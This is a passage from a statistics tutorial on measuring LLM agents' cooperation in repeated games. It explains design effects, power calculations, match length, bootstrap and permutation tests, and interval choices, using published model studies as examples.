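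Repeated judgements by language models show this limit in a simple form. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models whether each of 150 answers agreed with a reference answer, and put every question to each model ten times. The queries were separate, so no rating could react to an earlier one. The ratings were still highly correlated, because a model tends to misjudge the same answers every time. Across models and prompts, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the least correlated model, Qwen3-1.7B, doubling the number of ratings to twenty would raise this from 1.81 to 1.89, and the limit is 1.99. (The figures beyond ten ratings are extrapolations that assume the same ρ.)

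Other dependence fades. An agent may retaliate for a few rounds and then return to its usual behaviour, so that round 3 says a lot about round 4 but almost nothing about round 30. In the simplest version, the correlation between choices k rounds apart is ρ₁ᵏ, where ρ₁ is the lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between choices in adjacent rounds. The design effect is then

1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/m) ρ₁ᵏ, summed over k from 1 to m − 1,

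which approaches (1 + ρ₁)/(1 − ρ₁) in long matches. For ρ₁ = 0.5 the limit is 3, and for ρ₁ = 0.8 it is 9. Because the design effect stops growing, the information in a match eventually rises in proportion to its length.

The next table compares an agent with fading dependence (ρ₁ = 0.8) and an agent with lasting dependence (ρ = 0.317). Both have a design effect of 7.0 in 20-round matches.

| Rounds per match | Independent observations per match, fading | Independent observations per match, lasting |
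|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 11.6 | 3.1 |
| 500 | 56.1 | 3.1 |

The order of the choices would distinguish these agents, but the total number of defections in each 20-round match would not. For the first agent, the correlation is 0.8 between adjacent rounds and about 0.1 between rounds ten apart, while for the second it is 0.317 at any distance. An evaluator checking this should measure each choice against the average of the whole condition, because measuring it against the average of its own match would remove any tendency that lasts the whole match.

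Dependence between rounds can last even if all matches begin alike. Akata and colleagues observed that GPT-4 refused to cooperate after a single defection, and this reaction to the history did not fade in the remaining rounds. In the running example, almost every match has either very few or very many defections, so there is little sign of fading there either.

Dependence is much weaker in some human contests. In *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs*, Parshakov (2026) studied professional Counter-Strike, a team shooter in which the winners of a round can buy better weapons for the next. He estimated the design effect by dividing the variance of first-half scores by the variance that independent rounds would produce, within forty bands of pre-match strength so that differences between strong and weak teams would not count as dependence between rounds. The resulting ρ was about 0.074. A half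 of 15 rounds carried as much information as 7.35 independent rounds, and a half of 12 carried as much as 6.60. So when the game's publisher shortened halves from 15 rounds to 12, a cut of one fifth, each half lost only about a tenth of its information.

His calculation treats every pair of rounds in a half as equally correlated, so a half could carry no more information than about 13.5 independent rounds, however long it was. An advantage in money or weapons seems more likely to fade over several rounds, in which case additional rounds would add more information than his model predicts.

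### Recovering a design effect from a published interval

A published rate, its confidence interval and the number of choices are enough to estimate a design effect, if the interval allows for dependence within matches. Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged. They recorded 200,000 decisions in total and calculated their intervals by resampling whole matches, so the intervals reflect dependence between rounds and between the two agents.

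At the smallest scale, xAI's Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27.4% of its 4,000 decisions, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.32. The decisions came from 200 matches, each with two agents and ten rounds. Half the width of the interval is 0.045, and dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.023. If the decisions were independent, the standard error would be √(0.274 × 0.726/4,000), or 0.0071. Squaring the ratio of the two standard errors gives about 10.6, but the published limits have only two decimals, so the true figure could be anywhere from 8 to 13. Using 10.6, the 4,000 decisions carry about as much information as 380 independent ones, or roughly two per match.

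Part of this design effect comes from pooling different prompts. At this scale, Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 12% in Arabic to 46% in French. Agents with the selfish persona cooperated about half the time, and agents with the cooperative persona about 5% of the time. Language accounts for about a sixth of the variance between matches, and persona for perhaps another quarter, assuming that an agent's choices don't depend on its partner's persona. Han and colleagues fixed this mix in advance, with 40 matches per language and equal numbers of each persona pairing. A rerun with the same mix would have the same proportions of languages and personas, so an interval for exactly this mix could be about a quarter narrower. A study with one language and one persona would have a different rate and a different variance, so the figure of 10.6 may not apply to it.

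Design effects also vary between models and payoff scales. The same calculation for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gives about 16 when payoffs are multiplied by 0.01 and about 4 when they are multiplied by 0.25. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it gives about 3 when payoffs are multiplied by 100. One reason is that some models are more likely than others to make the same choice throughout a match. Across all scales, Claude did so in 8.6% of its ten-round matches and Grok in 59.8%.

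Han and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment, which allows a direct check. They ran Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite again at four scales, and its cooperation rates differed from those of the first run by 0.2, 1.4, 0.2 and 3.8 percentage points. If the repeat had the same number of matches, the largest of these differences is about 4.1 standard errors when every decision counts as independent. A round-level test would conclude with great confidence that the model had changed between two runs of the same experiment. With match-level standard errors the difference is about 2.1, which is not very surprising as the largest of four. (The provider could have updated the model in the meantime, because its identifier does not specify a dated version.)

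### When choices alternate

Dependence is negative when a choice makes the opposite choice more likely in the next round. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open-weight models play ten-round matches of four different games. In half the matches, the agents exchanged a short, non-binding message before each round. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its action between adjacent rounds 94.4% of the time, and in 91.5% of cases it switched after every round of the match.

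For an agent whose behaviour doesn't drift over the match, the share of adjacent rounds in which it switches is

S = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ₁),

where p is the share of rounds in which it takes one of the two actions. Since 2p(1 − p) is never more than one half, any S above one half means that ρ₁ is negative. In the prisoner's dilemma without messages, Qwen cooperated 43.7% of the time and switched in 85.2% of adjacent rounds, which gives a ρ₁ of about −0.73. With messages, it cooperated 90.5% of the time and switched in 13.1%, and ρ₁ was about +0.24.

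An agent that strictly alternates cooperates in exactly five of ten rounds. Its cooperation rate is 50% in every match, so the variance between matches and the design effect are both zero. The average correlation ρ is only −1/9, even though ρ₁ is −1, because choices two, four, six or eight rounds apart are always the same. Qwen came close to this pattern in Harmony, a game in which cooperation gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. It switched after every round in 99.3% of cases. The design effect for its cooperation rate must therefore be below 0.1, and a round-level standard error would be more than three times too large.

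A negative ρ₁ does not always have this effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen alternated throughout in 80.3% of cases, which gives a cooperation rate of 50%. In the other cases, it switched between adjacent rounds only about a quarter of the time and cooperated in less than 20% of rounds. This difference in cooperation rates adds variance between matches, so the overall design effect could well be close to 1 even though adjacent choices are strongly negatively correlated.

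Round-level errors can be too wide for one measure and too narrow for another, even in the same matches. In 591 of Qwen's 600 Harmony matches without messages, both agents alternated throughout. In 73.4% of these they alternated in step, so they cooperated together in half the rounds. In the rest they were out of step and never cooperated together. The rate of mutual cooperation was therefore either 50% or 0% in each of these matches. The design effect for this measure is about 2.1, so its round-level errors are too narrow.

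Lorè and colleagues suggest that the alternation may reflect a tendency not to repeat the last action, but their experiment could not rule out other explanations. The five commercial models in the payoff-scaling study tended to repeat their previous move, so negative dependence may be uncommon. An evaluator should still estimate the design effect, because the sign of the dependence is unknown in advance.

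### How many matches to run

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size. Suppose an evaluator wants to distinguish a defection rate of 20% from one of 30%, with 80% power and a two-sided significance threshold of 5%. For independent observations, the number needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal quantiles for the threshold and the power. Here the bracket is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37, so n is about 290.

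At ten rounds per match, 29 matches per condition would provide 290 rounds. With ρ = 0.5, however, the design effect is 5.5, and the evaluator needs about 1,600 rounds, or 160 matches, per condition. With only 29 matches, the standard error of the difference is √(0.37 × 5.5/290), or 0.084. A true difference of 0.10 is just 1.2 standard errors, so a match-level test would have only about 22% power to detect it. Analysing the same matches by round would produce more significant results, but it would also find a significant difference about 40% of the time when the two conditions had the same true rate.

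Solving the formula for the difference gives the smallest effect that a planned experiment can reliably detect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for deciding whether an evaluation of fixed size is worth running. With 29 matches per condition and ρ = 0.5, an evaluator has 80% power only if the rate rises from 20% to about 45%.

The same calculation works without ρ if the evaluator has an estimate of the variance of match rates. Write s_A² and s_B² for these variances in the two conditions and d for the difference to detect. The number of matches per condition is then

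M = 7.85 × (s_A² + s_B²)/d²,

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² before rounding. In the running example the variances are 0.078 and 0.217. Ten matches per version can reliably detect only a difference of about 48 percentage points, while detecting 20 points would take about 58 matches per version. The d in this formula should be the smallest difference that would matter for the decision at hand. The difference observed in a small first experiment is a poor substitute, since it may be far from the true one.

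### Choosing the length of a match

Longer matches reduce the number of matches needed, but with lasting dependence they do so only slightly. Let starting a match cost c₀ and each round cost c₁. With M matches of m rounds, the total cost is M(c₀ + c₁m) and the variance of the estimated rate is σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/(Mm). The number of matches cancels out when the two are multiplied, and apart from the constant σ² this leaves

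c₀(1 − ρ)/m + c₁ρm + c₀ρ + c₁(1 − ρ).

The best length makes this product as small as possible, because it gives the lowest variance for any budget. Only the first two terms depend on m, and setting their derivative to zero gives

m* = √[(c₀/c₁) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If starting a match costs as much as ten rounds, the best length is about 9 rounds for ρ = 0.1 and about 3 for ρ = 0.5. With human players c₀ can be large, since researchers have to recruit people, bring them together and explain the rules. With language models c₀ is often close to zero, because the prompt usually contains the full instructions in every round, so the first round of a new match costs no more than another round of an old one. By the formula, the shortest possible match is then best.

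Growing prompts make long matches still more expensive. If the instructions take a tokens and each past round adds b, the prompts of an m-round match contain

am + bm(m − 1)/2

tokens in total. The next table uses a = 400, b = 40 and ρ = 0.5, and shows what one condition of the 20% against 30% comparison requires.

| Rounds per match | Matches | Total rounds | Input tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
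| 1 | 291 | 291 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 175 | 875 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 160 | 1,600 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 153 | 3,060 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 149 | 7,450 | 10.3 |

Going from 10 rounds to 20 reduces the number of matches needed by seven but multiplies the number of tokens by more than 2.5. Discounts for repeated text at the start of a prompt can offset some of the added cost. If a model writes out long reasoning before each choice, its output may cost more than the prompts, and the total cost then grows more nearly in proportion to the number of rounds.

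If the dependence between rounds weakens as they get further apart, longer matches reduce the number of matches needed much more. With ρ₁ = 0.8, the evaluator needs 158 matches of 10 rounds or 102 matches of 20. The longer design still uses about 1.7 times as many tokens, so it is worthwhile only if starting a match is costly or the evaluator wants to study the later rounds themselves.

A one-round match can't show retaliation, forgiveness or a slow breakdown of cooperation like the one between the two copies of Gemma, so the behaviour under study often sets a minimum match length. The evaluator should usually spend the remaining budget on more matches of that length. The formula for m* also assumes that the rate being estimated is the same at every length, which is not true if agents behave differently late in a match.

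For ten-round matches with short answers, the extra matches can be cheap. Han and colleagues' 2,000 matches per model used 17.8 million input tokens and only 80,000 output tokens, and cost between $3.68 for GPT-5.4 Nano and $67 for Grok 4.20. At Grok's price, running 160 matches in each of two conditions would cost about $11, while running 29 in each, which gives 22% power, would cost about $2.

### Estimating ρ from a pilot

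These calculations need a value for ρ or for the variance between matches. A pilot can provide one if it uses the same model, prompt, partner and match length as the main experiment. Gemini's design effect was about 16 at one payoff scale and 4 at another, so an estimate from one condition may be far off in a different one. Miller advises drawing whole groups of related questions when estimating variances from part of a data set, which for games means using complete matches.

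Small pilots estimate ρ imprecisely. If the true ρ is 0.5, an estimate from 20 ten-round matches has a standard error of about 0.09, according to an approximation for normally distributed data. A researcher whose estimate fell within two standard errors of the truth could plan anywhere from about 110 to 210 matches per condition for the comparison of 20% with 30%.

The estimate can be much worse if cooperation collapses only rarely. Version A's ten matches in the running example have a design effect of about 16, but it drops to 1.2 without match 8, in which Version A defected 18 times. An evaluator whose pilot missed such a match would conclude that the rounds were almost independent. If cooperation collapses in one match in ten, a pilot of ten matches has a 35% chance of containing no collapse.

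A cautious evaluator who doesn't want to rely on the pilot can plan as if each match gave only as much information as a single choice. The variance of a match's defection rate can't exceed p(1 − p), the variance of a single choice, so this plan always includes enough matches if the assumed rates are right. For the comparison of 20% against 30%, it requires about 290 matches per condition instead of 160. At the price of Grok's matches, the whole experiment would cost about $20.

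Lowering the temperature to reduce random variation is not a good way to reduce the number of matches needed. Miller gives an example of true-or-false questions on which a model's probabilities of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each probability becomes 0 or 1, and their variance across questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. In a repeated game, a lower temperature could similarly make choices within a match more alike.

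### Stopping rules

Running matches until the difference becomes significant produces too many false positives. If an evaluator tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the planned matches and stops at the first significant result, the probability of a false positive is about 14% instead of 5%. An evaluator who wants to test early can choose the number of tests in advance and use a stricter threshold. With five equally spaced tests, a threshold of about 0.016 for each keeps the overall rate at 5%. These figures assume a valid match-level test. Repeatedly checking round-level p-values would add the error of treating rounds in the same match as independent.

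An experiment that stops once the confidence interval is narrow enough also needs a minimum number of matches, large enough that a rare collapse would probably have appeared. Version A did not defect in its first three matches, so the estimated standard error at that point was zero. Without a minimum, the experiment would have ended there with a defection rate of 0%.

Any rule for how many matches to run should count complete matches. If matches are cut short because both agents have started to defect, an average over rounds will again give too little weight to the matches that went badly. Alternating between conditions during the experiment also helps, because both conditions will have about the same number of matches if the budget runs out early, and any change the provider makes to the model will affect them about equally.

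Some matches will fail for technical reasons, and the plan should specify how to handle them. Lorè and colleagues excluded 39 of their 19,200 matches because of malformed output, including 25 that had ended before round ten. When they repeated the analysis with the available data from those matches, none of their 96 comparisons gained or lost significance, which is unsurprising with so few failures. But if a model fails more often in matches where cooperation has broken down, replacing the failed matches would make it look more cooperative than it is.

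## Comparing conditions match by match

The simplest valid way to compare two conditions is to reduce each match to one number and analyze those numbers. In the running example, that number is the match's defection rate, so each version has ten rates. No match influenced another, so the twenty rates are independent, and ordinary methods for comparing two groups apply. The analyst doesn't need to know how the rounds within a match depend on each other, because the variation among the match rates already reflects that dependence.

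Biologists face the same choice when they take several images of one sample. *Analyzing nested experimental designs* describes how some researchers count every image as an observation while others first average the images of each sample, and how the two methods can give very different p-values for the same data. For matches of equal length, averaging within each match first discards detail about what happened in the match but doesn't make the p-value too small.

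### Welch's t-test

Write x̄ for the average of a version's match rates, s² for their variance and M for the number of matches. Welch's t-test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error:

t = (x̄_B − x̄_A) / √(s_A²/M_A + s_B²/M_B).

The averages are 0.31 and 0.11 and the variances are 0.217 and 0.078, so the standard error is 0.172 and t is 1.16. Student's older version of the test assumes that both groups have the same variance, which looks doubtful here. Welch's version drops that assumption and adjusts the degrees of freedom, which determine how much to widen the interval because the variances are themselves estimates:

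(s_A²/M_A + s_B²/M_B)² / [(s_A²/M_A)²/(M_A − 1) + (s_B²/M_B)²/(M_B − 1)].

This gives 14.7 degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval extends 2.13 standard errors either side of the estimate. The interval for the difference of 20 percentage points runs from about −17 to +57 points, and p is about 0.26. The round-level analysis gave an interval of +12 to +28 points and a p-value below 0.00001.

The evaluator can't conclude from this that the two versions behave alike, because ten matches per version are too few to tell whether version B defects far more often than version A or somewhat less often.

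### Shuffling the match labels

A t-test assumes that the averages are roughly normally distributed, which is questionable for ten rates that are nearly all close to 0 or 1. A permutation test, which the clone study used on its runs, doesn't need this assumption. If the version made no difference to how matches went, every way of assigning ten matches to each version would have been equally likely. The p-value is the share of these assignments that give a difference between versions at least as large as the observed one.

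We can count the allocations exactly for the running example. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten matches out of twenty. The matches contain 84 defections in total, and version B has 62 of them, so an allocation is at least as extreme as the observed one if either version gets 62 or more. The four matches in which cooperation collapsed have 18, 19, 20 and 20 defections, and the other sixteen have only seven between them, so a version can reach 62 only if it has at least three of the four collapsed matches.

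- With all four, it always reaches 62. Its other six matches can be any of the remaining sixteen, which gives 8,008 allocations.
- With exactly three, it needs between three and five of the seven stray defections as well, depending on which three it has. Of the 45,760 such allocations, 15,466 qualify.

Version B therefore gets at least 62 in 23,474 allocations, and version A does in another 23,474. The p-value is 46,948/184,756, or 0.254, almost the same as the p-value from Welch's test.

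Other summaries of the same matches give different p-values. Counting matches with at least one defection (five of B's and four of A's) gives a p-value of 1, because nine matches can't be split more evenly than five and four. Counting matches with more defections than cooperative choices (three and one) gives 0.58. None of these is close to significant, but in a larger experiment the choice of summary could determine whether the result is significant.

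T-tests and permutation tests usually agree when the conditions have similar numbers of matches, but they may disagree when the numbers are very different and the data are skewed. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes a legal dispute over whether the phone company Verizon repaired its competitors' lines more slowly than its own. For one set of 1,664 repairs for Verizon's customers and 23 for a competitor's, the one-sided p-value was 0.0045 with a t-test that pooled the variances, 0.0300 with Welch's t-test and 0.0171 with a permutation test. Only the pooled test's p-value was below the 1% threshold for finding discrimination. The same problem can arise when an evaluator compares a thousand stored matches of an old model with twenty of a new one.

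The permutation test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, the two conditions have the same distribution of match results, not only the same average. If two versions have the same average defection rate but one varies much more from match to match, the test can produce too many false positives when the versions have unequal numbers of matches. Welch's test is the better choice when only the averages matter and there are many matches.

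Most experiments have too many allocations to list, so the analyst shuffles the labels at random r times. If x shuffles give results at least as extreme as the data, the p-value is (x + 1)/(r + 1). This counts the actual labelling as one of the shuffles, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/(r + 1). Chandrahas (2026) uses *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluations, to apply such a test to nine language models' scores on a benchmark, correcting for all 36 pairs. Five of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking have a corrected p-value of 0.0036. This is 36 times 0.0001, which is about the smallest p-value that 10,000 shuffles can give, so the true p-values may be much lower. To use such software on repeated games, an evaluator should give it a table with one row per match.

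### The match bootstrap

Many measures, such as the defection rate after mutual cooperation pooled over all matches, have no convenient formula for their standard error. The match bootstrap imitates repetitions of the experiment by drawing new sets of matches from the existing ones. It estimates the standard error from how much the measure varies across these sets.

1. Keep each match together as one record, with every round and the choices of all players.
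2. Draw matches at random from version A's matches, with replacement, until there are as many as the experiment had. Some matches will appear several times and others not at all. Do the same separately for version B.
3. If the design paired matches across conditions, for example by giving them the same seed, draw pairs instead of single matches.
4. Recompute the entire result from the redrawn matches, including every total, ratio and difference.
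5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 10,000 times. The standard deviation of the results is the bootstrap standard error, and the middle 95% of them form the percentile interval.

Step 2 keeps the number of matches per condition fixed, as the evaluator did when planning the experiment. Anything else the plan fixed, such as an equal number of matches in each language, should also stay fixed. Drawing separately within each language keeps differences between languages from widening the interval. This stratification needs a reasonable number of matches in every group, for a reason explained below.

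When both players are copies of the model under test, resampling them together matters because resampling them separately would treat their choices in the same match as independent. Lorè and colleagues resampled whole pairs of agents, separately for the matches with and without messages, so that their intervals allowed for dependence between the two agents as well as between rounds.

Shared seeds can link more than two matches. Han and colleagues used the same requested seeds and persona pairing at all ten payoff scales, so the matches form sets of ten. They resampled individual matches in their main analysis, then repeated the central tests with the set as the unit and reached the same conclusions.

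Pairing helps only if the paired matches tend to go well or badly together. Suppose the twenty matches in the running example had been ten pairs, in the order of the original table. The differences between B and A would then average 20 points with a standard error of 19.3, larger than the 17.2 without pairing, because no pair contains two collapses. The permutation test for paired data swaps the two labels within a pair, which flips the sign of that pair's difference. Of the 1,024 possible patterns of signs, 356 give a result at least as extreme as the observed one, so p is 0.35. The pairing is part of the design, so an evaluator can't switch to the unpaired analysis after seeing that it looks better.

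Ratios are easiest to get wrong in step 4. *A Proportional Random Effect Block Bootstrap for General Clustered Data* (2025) points out that when matches differ in length, redrawn data sets contain different numbers of rounds. In the earlier example, one match has 5 rounds of constant defection and the other has 45 rounds of cooperation. A redrawn set has 10, 50 or 90 rounds, and its pooled defection rate is 100%, 10% or 0% respectively. Dividing the redrawn number of defections by the original 50 rounds would instead give 20%, 10% or 0%, which hides most of the uncertainty.

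A bootstrap interval can't be used to test whether a quantity is zero if that quantity is never negative. Han and colleagues measured sensitivity to payoff size by subtracting the lowest of ten cooperation rates from the highest, which gives a positive number even if payoff size has no effect. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was 8 percentage points, with an interval from 6 to 14, but no interval for this measure could have included zero. They therefore tested for an effect of payoff size by shuffling the payoff labels across whole pairs of agents.

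### Which interval to report

Several methods turn bootstrap results into a confidence interval. The percentile interval takes the middle 95% of the redrawn estimates. The studentised interval, or bootstrap-t, divides each redrawn estimate's distance from the original estimate by that redrawn sample's own standard error, then uses the distribution of these ratios in place of a t-table. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval adjusts the usual 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to allow for bias and skewness.

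For the difference between versions B and A, the methods give approximately these results:

| Method | 95% interval, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Round-level analysis | +12 to +28 |
| Match bootstrap, percentile | −10 to +50 |
| Welch's t | −17 to +57 |
| Match bootstrap, expanded percentile | −18 to +59 |
| Match bootstrap, studentised | −12 to +73 |

The percentile interval is too narrow. With M matches, a bootstrap standard error for an average is too small by a factor of √((M − 1)/M), because the redrawn matches vary around the sample's average rather than the true one. With ten matches the factor is 0.949, which reduces a standard error of 0.172 to 0.163. Unlike a t-test, the percentile interval also doesn't account for error in the estimated spread. Hesterberg calculates that for ten normally distributed observations, these two problems together make a nominal 95% interval miss the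 true average 4.8% of the time on each side, instead of 2.5%.

The factor depends on the number of matches in each separately drawn group. The standard error is 18% too small with three runs per condition and 29% too small with two. Hesterberg encountered the 29% error in a British survey of welfare fraud that had only two people in each stratum. An evaluator who stratifies ten matches by language, with two matches in each of five languages, would have the same problem.

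One simple correction is to draw nine matches instead of ten from each version, which restores the missing variance exactly for an average. Another is the expanded percentile interval in the table, which uses more extreme percentiles (0.86% and 99.14% for ten observations) and comes close to Welch's interval. BCa corrects neither problem, and it would change little here because both versions' match rates have a long upper tail, so the skewness largely cancels in the difference.

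The studentised interval performs best on skewed data in Hesterberg's simulations. For an exponential distribution, it needs about 100 observations to bring the error rate on each side within 10% of the nominal 2.5%, while the ordinary t interval needs about 5,000. In the running example, its upper limit is much higher than those of the other intervals, because redrawn data sets with few collapses have small standard errors as well as small differences. About 1% of redrawn data sets contain no collapsed match, and their ratios are around −13. With ten matches per version, such chance draws make the upper limit unstable.

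When there are few matches, the bootstrap has no advantage over Welch's test for comparing averages. People tend to think of the bootstrap as the method for small samples and classical formulas as the method for large ones, which Hesterberg calls "backward". The bootstrap's advantage is that it also works for measures that have no classical formula.

### Rare collapses and identical matches

Resampling cannot produce an event that the data don't contain. Suppose a version behaves like version A, with cooperation collapsing in one match in ten and an overall defection rate of 11%. In the 35% of ten-match experiments that contain no collapse, the observed defection rate will be around 2%, and a t or bootstrap interval will typically have an upper limit near 5%. A nominal 95% interval for this version therefore misses the true rate at least a third of the time.

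If every match gives the same value, all redrawn data sets are identical and the interval has zero width. A t interval also has zero width in this case. When the shared value is zero, we can instead compute an interval for the share of matches with at least one defection, because each match then has a yes-or-no outcome. For 0 matches out of 10, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28% and the exact Clopper-Pearson interval from 0% to 31%. An agent's defection rate can't be higher than its probability of defecting at least once in a match, so the same upper limits apply to the defection rate.

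Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions. Normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely. Even with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did well. When questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate, drawn from a common distribution, performed well at every sample size.

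That last result follows partly from the test's setup. The simulation drew the true values from the same distributions that the Bayesian model assumed, so a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched assumptions, and coverage generally stayed at least as good as with the normal approximation. Their grouped model assumes that success rates vary smoothly between groups. This assumption may fit poorly when cooperation either lasts through a match or collapses, although the distribution they use can also concentrate near 0 and 1.

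### Resampling rounds, blocks or two levels

If an analyst redraws single rounds instead of matches, the bootstrap repeats the mistake it was meant to correct. A redrawn version B would then nearly always have between 49 and 75 defections in 200 rounds, and the standard error of the difference would again be 0.039. Redrawing matches gives anywhere from no collapses, about 3% of the time, to seven or more. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the rule as "resample the cluster and never the row", where a cluster is a group of related observations.

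For some results, the same study had kept only an overall rate for 670 answers generated from 52 prompts, so it could not resample the prompts. It instead reported a Wilson interval calculated as if there were 52 observations, which is about 3.6 times as wide as one based on 670. Readers of published evaluations often have the same problem. If they have only a pooled defection rate and the number of matches, they can calculate a Wilson interval with the number of matches as the sample size. This treats each match as a single choice, which is cautious, but only slightly so when matches are as uniform as those in the running example.

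Some experiments consist of one very long match. A moving-block bootstrap cuts the match into overlapping blocks of b consecutive rounds, then draws blocks with replacement and joins them until the new sequence is as long as the original. This preserves dependence between rounds only within each block, so the method assumes that dependence fades well within b rounds. It also assumes that the agent's behaviour follows the same pattern throughout the match.

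Short blocks understate the standard error. In a 500-round match where adjacent rounds have a correlation of 0.8 and the correlation fades with distance, blocks of 5 rounds give a standard error about 64% of the true one, blocks of 20 give 89%, and blocks of 50 give 96%. But each redrawn sequence holds only ten blocks of 50, so the estimated standard error becomes noisy.

Even with a good choice of b, the block bootstrap measures only the uncertainty about how this match would continue on average, not about how another match would go. In match 2 of the running example, version B defected in every round, so any block bootstrap of that match gives a defection rate of 100% and a standard error of zero, although B never defected in five of its ten matches. An evaluator who can run 500 rounds should nearly always split them across several matches rather than play one long one.

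A two-level, or hierarchical, bootstrap first redraws groups and then redraws observations within each chosen group. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as more conservative than redrawing whole groups. This is because it counts some of the variation twice. If rounds were independent, each with variance σ², the rate in a match of m rounds would have variance σ²/m. Redrawing matches already captures this variance. Redrawing rounds within them adds about σ²/m again, which doubles the variance and makes the standard error 41% too large. In the running example, the standard error rises only from 0.163 to 0.164, because choices within a match are almost all alike. Redrawing single rounds also scrambles their order, which invalidates any measure that depends on the previous round.

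The method makes more sense one level up, such as when an evaluator has ten prompt wordings with ten matches under each and wants conclusions about wordings in general. The analysis can redraw wordings first, then whole matches within each chosen wording. Redrawing wordings alone would be enough for an average over many wordings. With only a few, bootstrap intervals are usually too narrow, and the extra variation from redrawing matches partly corrects this.

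### A study that counts games

The collective-risk experiment by Huynh and colleagues is a good example of this kind of analysis. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ends below 120 units, an equal share of 20 per player, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining money with probability p. The group maximizes its expected payoff by paying nothing when p is below one half and exactly 120 units in total when p is above one half.

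In 3,950 games with five commercial models, contributions barely changed with the risk. Four of the models paid close to 20 units at every positive risk level, and their average contributions at risks above and below one half differed by at most 0.2 units. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying could only lose them money. People who played under these rules in an earlier experiment responded much more strongly to the risk. Their groups met the target half the time when the risk was 90%, and never when it was 10%.

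Each game counts as one observation, and a model's value in a game is its average over the seats it holds. Confidence intervals come from resampling games. For games between copies of one model, the resampling is done separately within each risk level. Significance tests come from shuffling the condition labels across games. For ratios, such as the share of the best possible payoff that a model lost, the numerator and denominator are recomputed together. A simulation shows which models would spread if agents copied higher earners. Its uncertainty is estimated by resampling the games 1,000 times and rerunning the entire simulation each time.

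This analysis also provides an example of good evidence for a lack of change. When Huynh and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 0.4 units out of 40 more than before (p = 0.25, interval from −0.2 to +0.9 units). The p-value is almost the same as in the running example, but this interval rules out any change of practical importance, while the interval in the running example allows a difference of 57 percentage points.

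Even when the game is the unit of analysis, a statistically significant difference can shrink when the experiment is repeated. Grok 4.20 paid 6.2 units more at a risk of 90% than at 10% (p = 0.009), and 6.1 more at temperature zero. The difference was 1.9 units in the repeat and 1.0 with a reworded prompt, so Huynh and colleagues did not treat it as a stable response to risk. Each combination of model, prompt and risk level had only ten games, so individual comparisons are imprecise despite the total of 3,950 games.

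The games also shared one list of ten random numbers, which decided every catastrophe in the experiment, and redrawing the games would not have accounted for this. All ten numbers were below 0.47. Across the eleven risk levels, 143 games between copies of one model missed the target. The risk levels implied about 69 catastrophes among these games, but 96 occurred. That excess would be more than four standard deviations if the 143 lotteries had been independent, but they used only ten draws. Huynh and colleagues avoided the problem by analysing expected payoffs, averaged over the lottery, instead of the payoffs that occurred. They could do this because the agents never saw the draws.

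### What match averages lose

Averaging over a match discards the order of moves, which can hide why a group failed. In the same experiment, Qwen3-235B contributed between 18 and 19 units on average at every positive risk level, close to the equal share of 20, but its groups reached the target in only 2 of 110 games. It contributed 2 units in 99% of its decisions in the first nine rounds, but in the last round 95% of its seats contributed nothing. If every seat had repeated its ninth-round move, all 110 games would have succeeded.

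A better summary can recover some of this. Huynh and colleagues also measured how much a model paid after the outcome was settled. Alongside five partners who always paid 4 units, Grok wasted 16.2 units per game this way and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite wasted none. This measure is still one number per game, so the same tests apply. An evaluator who suspects that cooperation collapses late in the match could compare defection in the last five rounds, or the round of the first defection.

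Other information is harder to preserve in a single number. An agent that alternates and an agent that cooperates for half the match and then defects both have a cooperation rate of 50%. The rate also doesn't distinguish an agent that attacked a peaceful partner from one that retaliated. The partner's previous move and the round number change within a match, so a comparison of match averages can't adjust for them or estimate their effects. Doing either requires analyzing individual rounds while still treating matches as the independent units.

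## Regression and mixed models for binary choices

Comparing match rates is usually enough when an experiment has two conditions and matches of equal length. Regression is worth the extra work when several things vary at once. For example, an evaluator may want to compare two versions of a model while controlling for the prompt, the opponent and the round number, or to test whether the gap between the versions grows during a match. Regression also helps when matches differ in length, or when every prompt is paired with every opponent (a crossed design), so that two matches can share a prompt, an opponent, both or neither.

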